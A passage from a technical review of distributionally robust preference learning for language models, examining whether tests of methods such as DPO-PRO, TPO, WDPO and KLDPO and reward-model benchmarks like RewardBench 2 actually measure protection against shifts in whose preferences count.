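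Win rates are closer to preference learning than MATH is, because they involve a judgement between two responses, but they are averages over prompts, with one judge. In an ablation by Zhu and colleagues on the dialogue data, the Mistral 7B model wins 72.8% of comparisons with LIRE, 65.0% with the exponential weights alone, and 84.0% with the full method. The 7.8-point drop with the weights alone could mean that worst-case training gave up average quality to help some badly served part of the data, or that the weights simply made the model worse. A developer can't tell which from the win rate, and one who relied on it would discard the weights-only version either way.

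*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* has a test that matches its claim more closely. Its method, DPO-PRO, protects against noise in the preference labels. In place of a single label, it uses a soft score q, the estimated share of people who prefer the first response, and lets the opponent replace q by any p with

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ is the radius. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, a reward model defines the true shares. The researchers switch a fraction α of the preferences in training and use the true shares for testing.

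Here we can calculate whether the test distribution lies in the ambiguity set. If 90% truly prefer the first response and α is 0.2, the training share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The set contains the true share if its radius ρ is at least 0.16² / (0.74 × 0.26) = 0.13. A pair on which everyone agrees needs the largest radius, α/(1 − α) = 0.25, so a set with that radius contains the true share for every pair.

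Jian and Yang ran a related test using only the label part of TPO. They reversed 10% to 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean pairs. The largest label radius they tried was 0.2, but restoring a reversed label would take a radius of 1, so the clean version of a reversed pair lies outside the set. They also chose the radius on clean validation pairs, which a developer with corrupted data might not have.

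| Method | Claimed protection | Test | Is the test distribution in the ambiguity set? | Unseen group of people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, WDPO | Shifts in prompts, responses and labels together | Open LLM Leaderboard | Not in the KL ball around the dataset; unknown for Wasserstein | No |
| TPO | Shifts in group proportions, prompts and labels | Open LLM Leaderboard | No, since the set keeps the training responses fixed | No |
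| TPO, label part only | Reversed training labels | Accuracy on clean pairs | Not for the reversed pairs | No |
| DoRA | Synthetic responses in the training data | Win rates judged by GPT-4o, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Unknown, since the method sets a temperature and no radius | No |
| DPO-PRO | Noisy preference labels | UltraFeedback, with switched training labels and true test labels | Yes, if the radius is large enough for the share switched | No |

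The table leaves out the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Jian and Yang that shifted the preferences on purpose. Of the tests it lists, only the one for DPO-PRO uses a test distribution known to lie in the ambiguity set if the radius is large enough.

A test distribution inside the set may still be far from the worst one. For the pair with a true share of 0.9 and a training share of 0.74, a model with a margin of 1 for the response that most people prefer has an expected loss of 0.57 on the training share. With ρ = 0.25, the opponent can lower the share to 0.52, which raises the loss to 0.79. The clean test instead raises the share to 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.41. Removing noise makes the majority larger, so the clean test is easier than the training data for any pair that the model orders as the majority does. It is a fair test of whether a method can learn from noisy labels,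 but testing the worst case would require moving the shares towards the minority.

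## Do reward-model benchmarks come closer?

In a reward-model benchmark, a reward model scores several responses to the same prompt, and the tester checks whether the right one scores highest. This measures preference accuracy, which is closer to what worst-case training is meant to improve than the ability to solve a competition problem is. But in the best-known benchmarks, every comparison has one answer that the designers consider right for everyone, so these benchmarks can't show how well a model serves people who disagree. Mandal and colleagues tested robust reward models on one of these benchmarks and found little overall gain.

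### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. The overall score is the mean of the scores in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, on which leading models score 20 or more points lower. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots. It was still in use in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language models as judges.

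| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It gives the correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
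| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any color of the rainbow |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model is correct only if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing gets 25% of prompts right. A model that scores the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time would get 73% of prompts right if its errors were independent. The result could be from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the errors fall on the same prompt.

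The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. The domain scores show weaknesses that the mean can hide. Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks fifth by its mean of 79.5% but second by its lowest domain score, 61.9%. However, all 21 models score lowest on precise instruction following. The lowest score therefore reflects the hardest task, which may be unrelated to whether a model serves some group of people badly.

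### Whose preferences count?

Malik and colleagues deliberately leave out disagreement to avoid favouring some groups' preferences. They drop about 30% of the Factuality items because two language models disagree about which response is accurate. They also exclude subjective matters and underspecified requests from Safety.

The wine stain prompt would fit only in Ties, if at all, because the short answer and the long one are both correct. Ties rewards a model for keeping the gap between correct answers' scores small, so a reward model that is indifferent between the two answers would do well, even though the office workers and the chemistry students each have a clear preference. Switching from one group's preferences to the other's would not change any score in the benchmark.

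*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases part of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. This part contains 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 people, fewer than three per person on average. The accuracy measure excludes comparisons that the voter called a tie. Because Frick and colleagues pool the votes so that no individual's taste dominates, a reward model scores well by agreeing with the majority.

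About 55% of the prompts are in English, with 1,823 in Chinese and 1,779 in Russian. Calculating accuracy separately for each language would be a step towards worst-group accuracy. But people who write in Russian may ask different questions and prefer different answers, so a low score in one language could come from prompt shift, preference shift or both.

Malik and colleagues compared the two benchmarks on 17 of their own reward models and found a correlation of 0.89. Three of the 17 are poor models from a set of controls trained on reversed preference labels. Without these three, the correlation calculated from their published scores drops to 0.46. The remaining 14 models range from 50% to 73% on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on the human votes. A model's ability to spot errors apparently predicts only weakly how well it matches people's votes, even when all voters are pooled.

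### Robust reward models on RewardBench

For *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. Their total variation opponent shifts weight among the pairs in each batch. The table shows the models' mean accuracy on RewardBench over five runs, with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the base model.

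| Category | Average-loss training | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.5 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 87.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 45.0 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 33.5 |
| Safety | 81.0 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 71.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.8 | 68.9 | 71.4 | 52.1 |
| Mean | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 61.0 |

The best radius, 0.2, raises the mean by 0.6 points. The standard errors of the two means are 0.4 and 0.5, so the gain could easily be chance. The Reasoning score rises by 4.6 points, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6. The 2.5-point drop in Chat-Hard is less likely to be chance, because its standard errors are only 0.4 and 0.6.

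Chat-Hard was already the lowest category, so a developer who chose by the lowest score would keep average-loss training. This result doesn't support the idea that protection against reweighting carries over to the lowest-scoring part of an unfamiliar test. It doesn't refute the robust objective either, because Chat-Hard lies outside that objective's ambiguity set.

The collapse at larger radii probably comes from how the opponent weights the pairs. The batch size is 16 pairs per device. If the opponent weights 16 pairs at a time, a radius of 0.4 lets it put 46% of the weight on the pair with the highest loss, which may well be mislabelled, and none on the six with the lowest.

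Mandal and colleagues also break down the results of a single run. RewardBench's Reasoning score is half mathematics and half code. At a radius of 0.2, accuracy on the mathematics pairs rises from 47.7% to 61.7%, while the average over six programming languages rises only from 82.8% to 83.9%. Mathematics makes up an eighth of the overall mean, so its 14-point gain adds 1.75 points to that mean, more than the run's overall gain of 1.6 points.

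They highlight an even larger gain in mathematics, 23.4 points at a radius of 0.4, but that run was not typical. Its overall mean was 74.6%, compared with 61.0% over five runs at the same radius.

The mathematics pairs also have a flaw, which Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *reWordBench*. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model can therefore score well by favoring boxed answers. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. The gain from robust training could come from better assessment of the mathematics or only from a change in how the model scores formatting. Testing both reward models on the swapped pairs would help to distinguish these explanations. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear why a robust objective should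 improve reasoning.

The overall gain also disappears with a larger base model. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the mean falls from 79.3% to 77.6% at a radius of 0.1 and to 78.8% at 0.2.

The other two test sets are HHH-Alignment, which compares responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which compares answers in two-turn conversations. The Gemma reward models' accuracy barely changes on either. At a radius of 0.2, it goes from 83.3% to 82.4% on HHH-Alignment and from 72.7% to 72.9% on MT-Bench.

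One variant comes closer to testing an unseen group. Mandal and colleagues removed hh-rlhf, a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, from the training data and tested on HHH-Alignment again. Accuracy with average-loss training fell to 78.2%, while robust training with a radius of 0.2 reached 80.6%, recovering almost half of the drop. But a radius of 0.4 gave 76.9%, and a radius of 0.8 gave 80.6% again. The test has only about 220 comparisons, so the 2.4-point lead amounts to about five of them. The variant also leaves out a data source, whose annotators may have much the same preferences as everyone else's.

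The paper's strongest results come from robust DPO rather than the reward models. With Mistral and a radius of 0.4, accuracy rises from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH-Alignment and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT-Bench, but only from 69.5% to 71.5% on new examples from Unified-Feedback. One would expect robustness to produce this pattern of larger gains away from the training data. With Gemma at the same radius, accuracy rises by 3.3 points on MT-Bench but falls by 0.7 points on HHH-Alignment.

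### The same comparison in other words

Rewording "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" as "How can I remove a red wine stain from a cotton shirt?" should not change which of two answers is better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues test this on RewardBench with 28 transformations. Some use fixed templates, such as extra quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, speech recognition errors and paraphrases by a language model, and do not always preserve the meaning exactly. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. Most of the 28 apply the same change to both responses, so that style does not favour either.

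They also trained a reward model with a penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores, and compared this regularized model with an ordinary one:

| Category | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, transformed | Regularized, original text | Regularized, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
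| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The ordinary model is more accurate on the original text in all four categories, but the regularized model is more accurate on the transformed text in three of them. A developer who relied on RewardBench would therefore choose the model that handles rewording less well. This reversal is possible whenever an opponent can change the text, and it occurs here in real reward models.

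The size of the drop is not enough to judge a model by, because a model can have a smaller drop simply by starting lower. On Safety, the regularized model loses 5.8 points and the ordinary one loses 9.2, but the ordinary model still scores higher after the transformations.

These averages also include misleading changes that no ordinary user would make, such as marking every line of the correct program "bad" and every line of the wrong one "good". Paraphrase alone is closer to a natural prompt shift, although it rewords the responses too. Under paraphrase, the ordinary model loses 5.0 points in Chat, 6.6 in Chat-Hard, 11.8 in Safety and 4.9 in Reasoning. The regularized model loses only 1.4 points in Chat and 3.9 in Safety. But it loses about as much as the ordinary model in Chat-Hard (6.4 points) and Reasoning (5.5), even though its training penalized inconsistency under paraphrase.

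Other researchers have adopted the test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses it to compare three training methods on Gemma and Qwen base models. The test would also suit WDPO and TPO, which aim to protect against small changes in wording, since one can calculate the reward implied by any DPO model. But it covers only a narrow shift, because people still ask the same question, such as the one about wine on a shirt, and want the same answer.

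### Does a better score lead to a better policy?

Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

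They then used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The correlations below are calculated from their published results for these models.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Correlation with result after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All but the three poor ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
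| Nine good ones that match the language model's family and training prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1% on nine tests. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9%, raised this only to 54.5%, while one that scored 49.8% raised it to 60.2%. The first was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and the second on a Tulu model. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same family as the language model it trains. Among the nine reward models that do, the result after PPO varies by only 1.2 points, so the benchmark has little variation to predict.

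Two of the 17 reward models come from the right family but were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The language model reached 57.0% and 58.5% with them, lower than with any of the nine matching reward models. Yet both score higher than seven of those nine on RewardBench 2, so the benchmark scores did not reflect the damage done by this real prompt shift.

All these results are based on the trained model's mean score on capability tests. Frick and colleagues instead trained language models with different reward models and let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their responses. Of the measures based on human preferences, plain accuracy best predicted the outcome of the vote. The RewardBench scores of top reward models were negatively correlated with that outcome. For nearly every measure, a low quantile of the scores across categories was a better predictor than the average.

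This is the best evidence for reporting the weakest category. A plausible explanation is that the language model drifts during training towards responses that the reward model overrates, and a weak category has many of these. But these categories are again kinds of prompts rather than groups of people.

The PPO experiments on RewardBench 2 do not show whether the mean or the lowest domain score better predicts the result after PPO. Matching training settings across the paper's tables gives domain scores for ten of the 17 reward models. Among these ten, the result after PPO has a correlation of −0.79 with the mean and −0.65 with the lowest domain score. Both correlations are negative mainly because the Llama-based reward models score well on the benchmark but give poor results when used in PPO, which hides any advantage of one measure over the other.

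*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak link between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and a weaker one when the benchmark's prompts differed from those in use. *R-Align* (2026) looks at reward models that write out their reasons before they choose. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance was only 0.366, partly because every model's accuracy was between 73% and 76%. A reward model can get the label right for a bad reason, such as a preference for the longer answer. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.947.

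A benchmark can do better when it targets the property the developer cares about. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes hard pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Reward models that did well on these pairs tended to produce policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting.

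## What happened when preferences were shifted on purpose?

When researchers train models on one set of preferences and test them on another, robust methods usually beat DPO. But these methods often beat DPO by about as much on the original preferences, which suggests that they produce better models in general and may not protect against the shift itself. In the most detailed experiment, by Jian and Yang, giving extra weight to the worst-served group barely changed accuracy for that group. None of the experiments tests models on a group of people absent from training.

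### From fear to anger

Xu and colleagues started from a public collection of short texts labelled by emotion. They trained a classifier based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score texts for sadness, joy, love, anger and fear, and combined two of the scores into a reward:

r(α) = α · anger + (1 − α) · fear

A second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same texts, wrote two completions for each prompt. A simulated annotator chose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model with α = 0.1, which mostly favored fearful text. The researchers trained models on these choices with DPO, WDPO and KLDPO, then evaluated them at other values of α that increasingly favored angry text.

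DPO did best when α was close to its training value and got much worse as α rose, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed roughly level and overtook it. The same happened when the two rewards were multiplied (anger^α · fear^(1−α)) instead of added.

KLDPO could in principle cover this shift. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the simulated annotator never has a very strong preference. Given a completely fearful text and a completely angry one, it picks the fearful one 69% of the time at α = 0.1 and 27% of the time at α = 1. The KL divergence between those two patterns of choice is 0.37, the largest for any pair of completions. A KL ball of radius 0.37 around the training population therefore contains every test annotator, provided the prompts and completions stay the same. This makes the shift a fairer test of KLDPO than the leaderboard, though the radius is unknown for a model trained at a fixed temperature.

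The level curves are weaker evidence than they look. When the rewards are added, a model's mean reward at any α depends only on its mean anger score and its mean fear score. Each curve is then a straight line, so testing at more values of α adds no information. The invented models below show how different kinds of training can flatten the line.

| Invented model | Mean fear | Mean anger | Reward at α = 0.1 | Reward at α = 0.9 |
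|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| DPO stopped halfway | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Robust method | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The model with no preference training has the most stable reward. Stopping DPO halfway also gives a flatter line and a better score at α = 0.9 than training it fully. A robust method is shown to help only if it outperforms a more conservatively trained DPO model that does equally well on the training preferences. To check this, one could train DPO with several values of β, plot mean fear against mean anger for each model, and see whether WDPO and KLDPO lie above the resulting curve.

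### Objectives left out of training

The second test by Xu and colleagues uses ArmoRM, the reward model from their leaderboard experiment, which gives 19 ratings. They had LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct write two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and chose the preferred one by an equal mixture of two ratings. They scored the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score.

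They describe three of the five measures as unseen in training, but the number depends on which two ratings supplied the labels.

| Ratings used for the training labels | Test measures not used as labels |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness and complexity | All five |
| Helpfulness (UltraFeedback version) and coherence | Four |
| Correctness and helpfulness (HelpSteer version) | Three |

The overall score is always a borderline case, because it combines all 19 ratings, including the two used in training.

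An unseen rating is also a much smaller shift than an unseen population. All 19 ratings come from the same network, and a response that it rates as correct will probably also be rated as helpful. If two ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, they order 80% of pairs the same way. A model trained on one would then do well on the other even if it weren't robust.

WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures after training on each of the three pairs. When the training labels came from correctness and helpfulness, the robust models did better even on those two ratings, although one would expect a worst-case objective to reduce performance on the training preferences in exchange for protection elsewhere.

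In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of honesty and complexity, then tested on mixtures ranging from all honesty to all complexity. They report that both robust methods clearly beat DPO towards either end. Because mean reward changes linearly with the mixture, a model's lead at the midpoint is the average of its leads at the two ends. The midpoint is the training mixture, so the robust models must also have been clearly ahead with no shift.

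Overfitting by DPO could explain this. All the models in the five-measure test trained for four passes through the data. In their leaderboard experiment, Xu and colleagues used the same base model and chose to stop DPO early, after two passes. The training pairs were different, so two passes may not have been the best choice here, but a DPO model from an earlier pass would be an easy comparison to add. Alternatively, the robust losses may simply lead to higher rewards, since DPO minimises a loss on pairs and does not maximise reward directly.

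Sahu and Wells (2025) repeated both the emotion test and the ArmoRM test in *DRO-REBEL*. They report that their method outperforms earlier robust methods on unseen mixtures of preferences. However, unlike WDPO and KLDPO, it uses additional ambiguity sets and replaces the DPO loss with REBEL's regression on reward differences. An improvement over WDPO could therefore come entirely from REBEL, so measuring the effect of optimizing for the worst case requires a comparison with non-robust REBEL.

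They also tested on the HH-RLHF conversations without training on them. This is a broader shift than another mixture of the same two emotions, but again to a new data source, not a separate group of people.

### Five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested their group-robust training on real people's opinions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and the answers given in different countries. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on data from five countries, with 309 to 712 items each, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They report that, compared with non-robust methods, their training improved performance for the worst-performing groups, reduced differences in loss between groups and raised accuracy.

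This experiment comes closer than the others in this section to the original worry about regional differences, because the groups are populations and their members can really disagree. The countries are fairly balanced in size. The smallest must account for between 10% and 16% of the data, so average-loss training already gives it a reasonable weight. If robust training helps a lot, it is therefore more likely because a country's answers are hard to learn than because the country has a small share of the data.

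All five countries were in the training data, so no group was unseen, and fine-tuning did not include prompts that name a sixth. The results support the claim that group weights can help the worst-served of several known populations, but they do not directly show whether the weights would help a population absent from the training data.

### Six clusters in new proportions

Jian and Yang used the emotion texts for a test that covers more kinds of shift. They kept five emotions and again rewarded a mixture of anger and fear. A fine-tuned model generated eight completions for each prompt, which consisted of the first four tokens of a text. At α = 0.2, the highest-scoring completion became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

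The dataset has no groups of people, so they divided the pairs into six clusters by the similarity of their prompts and responses. In training, the clusters made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the pairs. They then built four shifted test sets:

- **Group shift:** all six clusters have equal shares.
- **Prompt shift:** at most one word in each prompt becomes a synonym, chosen from a list covering "feel", "happy", "sad", "angry", "afraid" and "love".
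- **Preference shift:** α changes from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Combined shift:** all three changes occur together.

The table gives preference accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three random seeds. The "skewed" test set has the training proportions, and the "uniform" test set has equal shares. The last three variants of TPO each use only one of its components.

| Method | Average, skewed | Worst cluster, skewed | Average, uniform | Worst cluster, uniform |
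|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 81.65 | 77.06 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 82.72 | 78.90 |
| TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 |
| TPO, group only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 |
| TPO, prompt only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 82.84 | 80.43 |
| TPO, preference only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 82.77 | 77.98 |

On the uniform test, full TPO beats DPO by 5.5 points on the worst cluster. The group-only variant, which uses only the component designed to help that cluster, beats DPO by 0.6 points. That difference is smaller than the standard deviations across seeds (0.9 for DPO and 1.4 for the group-only variant), so it is no evidence of improvement. The prompt-only variant beats DPO by 4.3 points.

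With LLaMA-3.2-1B, DPO, the group-only variant and full TPO perform almost identically. Their worst-cluster accuracies on the uniform test are 83.44%, 83.39% and 83.50%. WDPO was 2.8 points ahead of DPO on Qwen but is 2.6 points behind on LLaMA, at 80.86%, and its average accuracy is below DPO's on all four shifted tests.

The group-only variant also stands in for GR-DPO, although its opponent could not choose every mixture of groups. The total variation distance between the skewed proportions and equal shares is 0.32, but the largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so the uniform test lies outside the group component's ambiguity set. An opponent with a radius of 0.2 can still raise the smallest cluster's weight from 3% to 23%, more than its share in the uniform test, so the radius alone may not explain the weak result. Another possible cause is that a small cluster has few examples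 to learn from, which a larger weight doesn't change.

A simulation by Sahu and Wells suggests that theory is little help in choosing a large enough radius for the ambiguity set. They trained a simple policy on data from several simulated groups, with an ambiguity set around the observed group proportions. When the radius shrank quickly as the dataset size n grew, the parameters converged at the fast rate of n^(−1/2), but the set no longer reliably contained the distribution that generated the data. When the radius was large enough for the set to contain that distribution, the rate slowed towards n^(−1/4).

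Their rule sets the radius, measured by the chi-squared (Pearson) divergence, to a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by the number of examples, n. With six groups, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.0011. Moving from the skewed proportions to equal shares requires a radius of 0.97, almost 900 times as large. A radius that protects against sampling error can therefore be far too small for a new population, even one made up entirely of known groups.

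### A score that should not have moved

Changing the clusters' proportions should not change the accuracy on each cluster, so the worst cluster's accuracy should be the same on the skewed and uniform tests, apart from sampling error. But on Qwen it falls for all seven methods, with drops ranging from 0.3 points for the preference-only variant to 5.2 points for WDPO.

The most obvious explanation is that some clusters have very few test pairs. Jian and Yang don't give the size of their test sets, but if the skewed set had 1,000 pairs, only 30 would come from the smallest cluster, and each would account for 3.3 points of that cluster's accuracy. A uniform set of the same size would have about 167 pairs from that cluster.

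Sampling error would usually make worst-cluster accuracy higher on the uniform set, though. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, and this effect should be greater on the skewed set because its small clusters are noisier. The seven falls are probably weaker evidence against chance than they look, because the methods were probably scored on the same pairs. If the few skewed-set pairs from a hard cluster happened to be easy, all seven skewed-set scores would be too high.

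Another problem is that accuracy within the clusters must have changed between the two tests. WDPO averages 82.7% accuracy on the uniform set, but its worst cluster on the skewed set has 84.1%. Changing only the clusters' proportions couldn't bring the average below the accuracy of the worst cluster. The same pattern appears with full TPO and the prompt-only variant.

Sampling could still explain this if each set has about a thousand pairs, but that would be much less likely with ten thousand, and one would then have to look at how the sets were built. For example, if the clustering ran separately on each test set, the "worst cluster" in one might not correspond to any cluster in the other. The accuracy and number of pairs for each cluster would settle whether sampling explains the result.

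In the meantime, readers can roughly check the two test sets against each other, since a method's true lead over DPO on a given cluster should be the same in both.

| Method | Worst-cluster lead over DPO, skewed | Worst-cluster lead over DPO, uniform |
|---|---|---|
| TPO | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| TPO, prompt only | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| WDPO | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| TPO, preference only | 0.5 | 1.8 |
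| TPO, group only | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The leads differ by 1.1 to 3.6 points between the two sets. Full TPO and the prompt-only variant are far enough ahead on both sets that they probably help the worst cluster on Qwen. The group-only variant is ahead on one set and behind on the other, as one would expect if its true effect were close to zero.

### Did each component guard against its own shift?

If each of TPO's components protects against a different kind of shift, a variant with only one component should do especially well on the test for that component's shift. The next table shows each variant's average accuracy minus DPO's on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

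| Variant | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | −1.97 | +1.16 | +0.29 | −0.62 | −0.54 |
| Prompt only | −0.94 | +1.04 | +1.52 | +2.09 | +1.77 |
| Preference only | −1.23 | +0.97 | +1.13 | +0.35 | +0.64 |
| Full TPO | +0.08 | +2.81 | +2.30 | +2.51 | +2.65 |

The preference-only variant gains least on the preference shift, and the prompt-only variant gains most. Under the group shift, all three variants gain about one point. The group-only variant is the only one that does best on the shift it targets, and its lead over the other two there is about 0.1 to 0.2 points. The components look more like general regularisers than separate kinds of protection. In a sensitivity analysis on LLaMA-3.2-1B, changing the group radius also had only a mild effect.

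The best evidence for robustness in these experiments comes from full TPO, which matches DPO when nothing shifts and leads by more than 2 points in all four shifted tests. The standard deviations across seeds are about 1 point or less, so training randomness alone is unlikely to explain the leads.

This result does not hold for every base model. Jian and Yang repeated the comparison on two larger models, for a total of four. The figures below are TPO's lead over DPO in percentage points, and those in the shifted-test columns are averages over all four shifts.

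| Base model | Average accuracy, no shift | Average accuracy, shifted | Worst cluster, no shift | Worst cluster, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.08 | 2.57 | 7.34 | 4.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.09 | 3.95 | 0.64 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.82 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.31 | 5.24 | 4.52 | 4.72 |

TPO's lead in average accuracy grows under shift for the two Qwen models and shrinks or stays the same for the two LLaMA models. Jian and Yang highlight its 5.2-point lead on LLaMA-3.2-3B, the largest under shift, but TPO is just as far ahead on that model without any shift. They also notice that, within each model family, TPO gains more in average accuracy where DPO does worse. This would make sense if TPO mainly corrected a poorly performing DPO run.

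### How the settings were chosen

TPO has five settings that plain DPO lacks: three radii, a penalty and a step size for the group weights. Jian and Yang searched a grid of values, and the full grid has 640 combinations. They kept the settings with the highest average accuracy on a validation set with the same skewed proportions, prompts and α as the training data.

An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't use the shifted test sets, which a developer who doesn't know what shift is coming couldn't use either. But because it selects for average validation accuracy, it can reject exactly the settings that a worst-case method is meant to find. A 10-point gain on the smallest cluster raises that average by only 0.3 points, so a setting with that gain would lose to plain training if it lowered accuracy on the other five clusters by more than 0.31 points on average.

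The developer could instead select by the accuracy of the worst cluster on the same validation set, since the clusters are already known. That would be noisier but closer to the objective. It might also test the group component more fairly, because the current rule favours small group radii. At the smallest radius tried, 0.01, the opponent can raise the weight of the 3% cluster only to 4%.

A large grid can also favour TPO for reasons unrelated to robustness. A run chosen as the best of many on a validation set will tend to do well on a test set from the same distribution, so part of TPO's lead without a shift may come from the search. Giving DPO an equally large search over its own settings, such as β, the learning rate and the number of training steps, would show how much of the lead does.

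### A mild change of preferences

The preference shift lowers DPO's average accuracy by only 3.9 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 86.9% to 82.9%, and by 1.8 points on LLaMA-3.2-1B, although the shift seems large. Fear counts four times as much as anger at α = 0.2 and a quarter as much at α = 0.8. On Qwen, DPO even does slightly better under all three shifts combined (82.6%) than under the group shift alone (81.8%).

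The way the pairs are built may explain why so little changes. Suppose a prompt has eight completions, of which one is fearful, two are angry and five are cheerful, and each scores 1 for the emotion it expresses and 0 for the others. At α = 0.2 the fearful completion gets 0.8, the angry ones 0.2 and the cheerful ones 0, so the training pair, made of the best and worst completions, is fearful against cheerful. If the test pairs are chosen the same way, the pair at α = 0.8 is angry against cheerful. A model that has learned to rank fear above anger and anger above cheer gets both pairs right, even though the two annotators disagree about which emotion is best.

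The annotators disagree mostly about how to rank fearful responses against angry ones, and picking the best and worst of eight responses tends to leave those pairs out. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model still avoids text that neither annotator likes. TPO's preference component guards against an opponent that reverses labels on existing pairs. The test instead replaces the pairs and reverses few of the model's rankings, so the component has little to protect against.

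A harder test would use the same completions but keep only the pairs that the two annotators order differently. A model that had perfectly learned the training preferences would get every one of those pairs wrong, and DPO's four-point drop would probably become much larger. The test would also show whether a robust method had learned to hedge between fear and anger or had only become better at recognizing cheerful text.

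## Has worst-case training helped unseen groups in other tasks?

Worst-case training mostly hasn't helped unseen groups in image and text classification. On two standard collections of datasets, it usually scored slightly lower than average-loss training on unseen groups. It has a much better record on known groups, meaning groups with examples in the training data. The usual method, group DRO, minimises the highest loss among the training groups. Ramesh and colleagues later adapted it to preference learning as GR-DPO.

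### Known groups

Sagawa and colleagues chose three tasks in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, a network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with artificial backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the network predicts whether a celebrity is blond, and blond men make up less than 1% of the data. In MultiNLI, a language model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions. Each group combines a label with a value of the misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land.

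The table compares networks that trained until they fitted the data with networks that stopped early. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Average-loss: average | Average-loss: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
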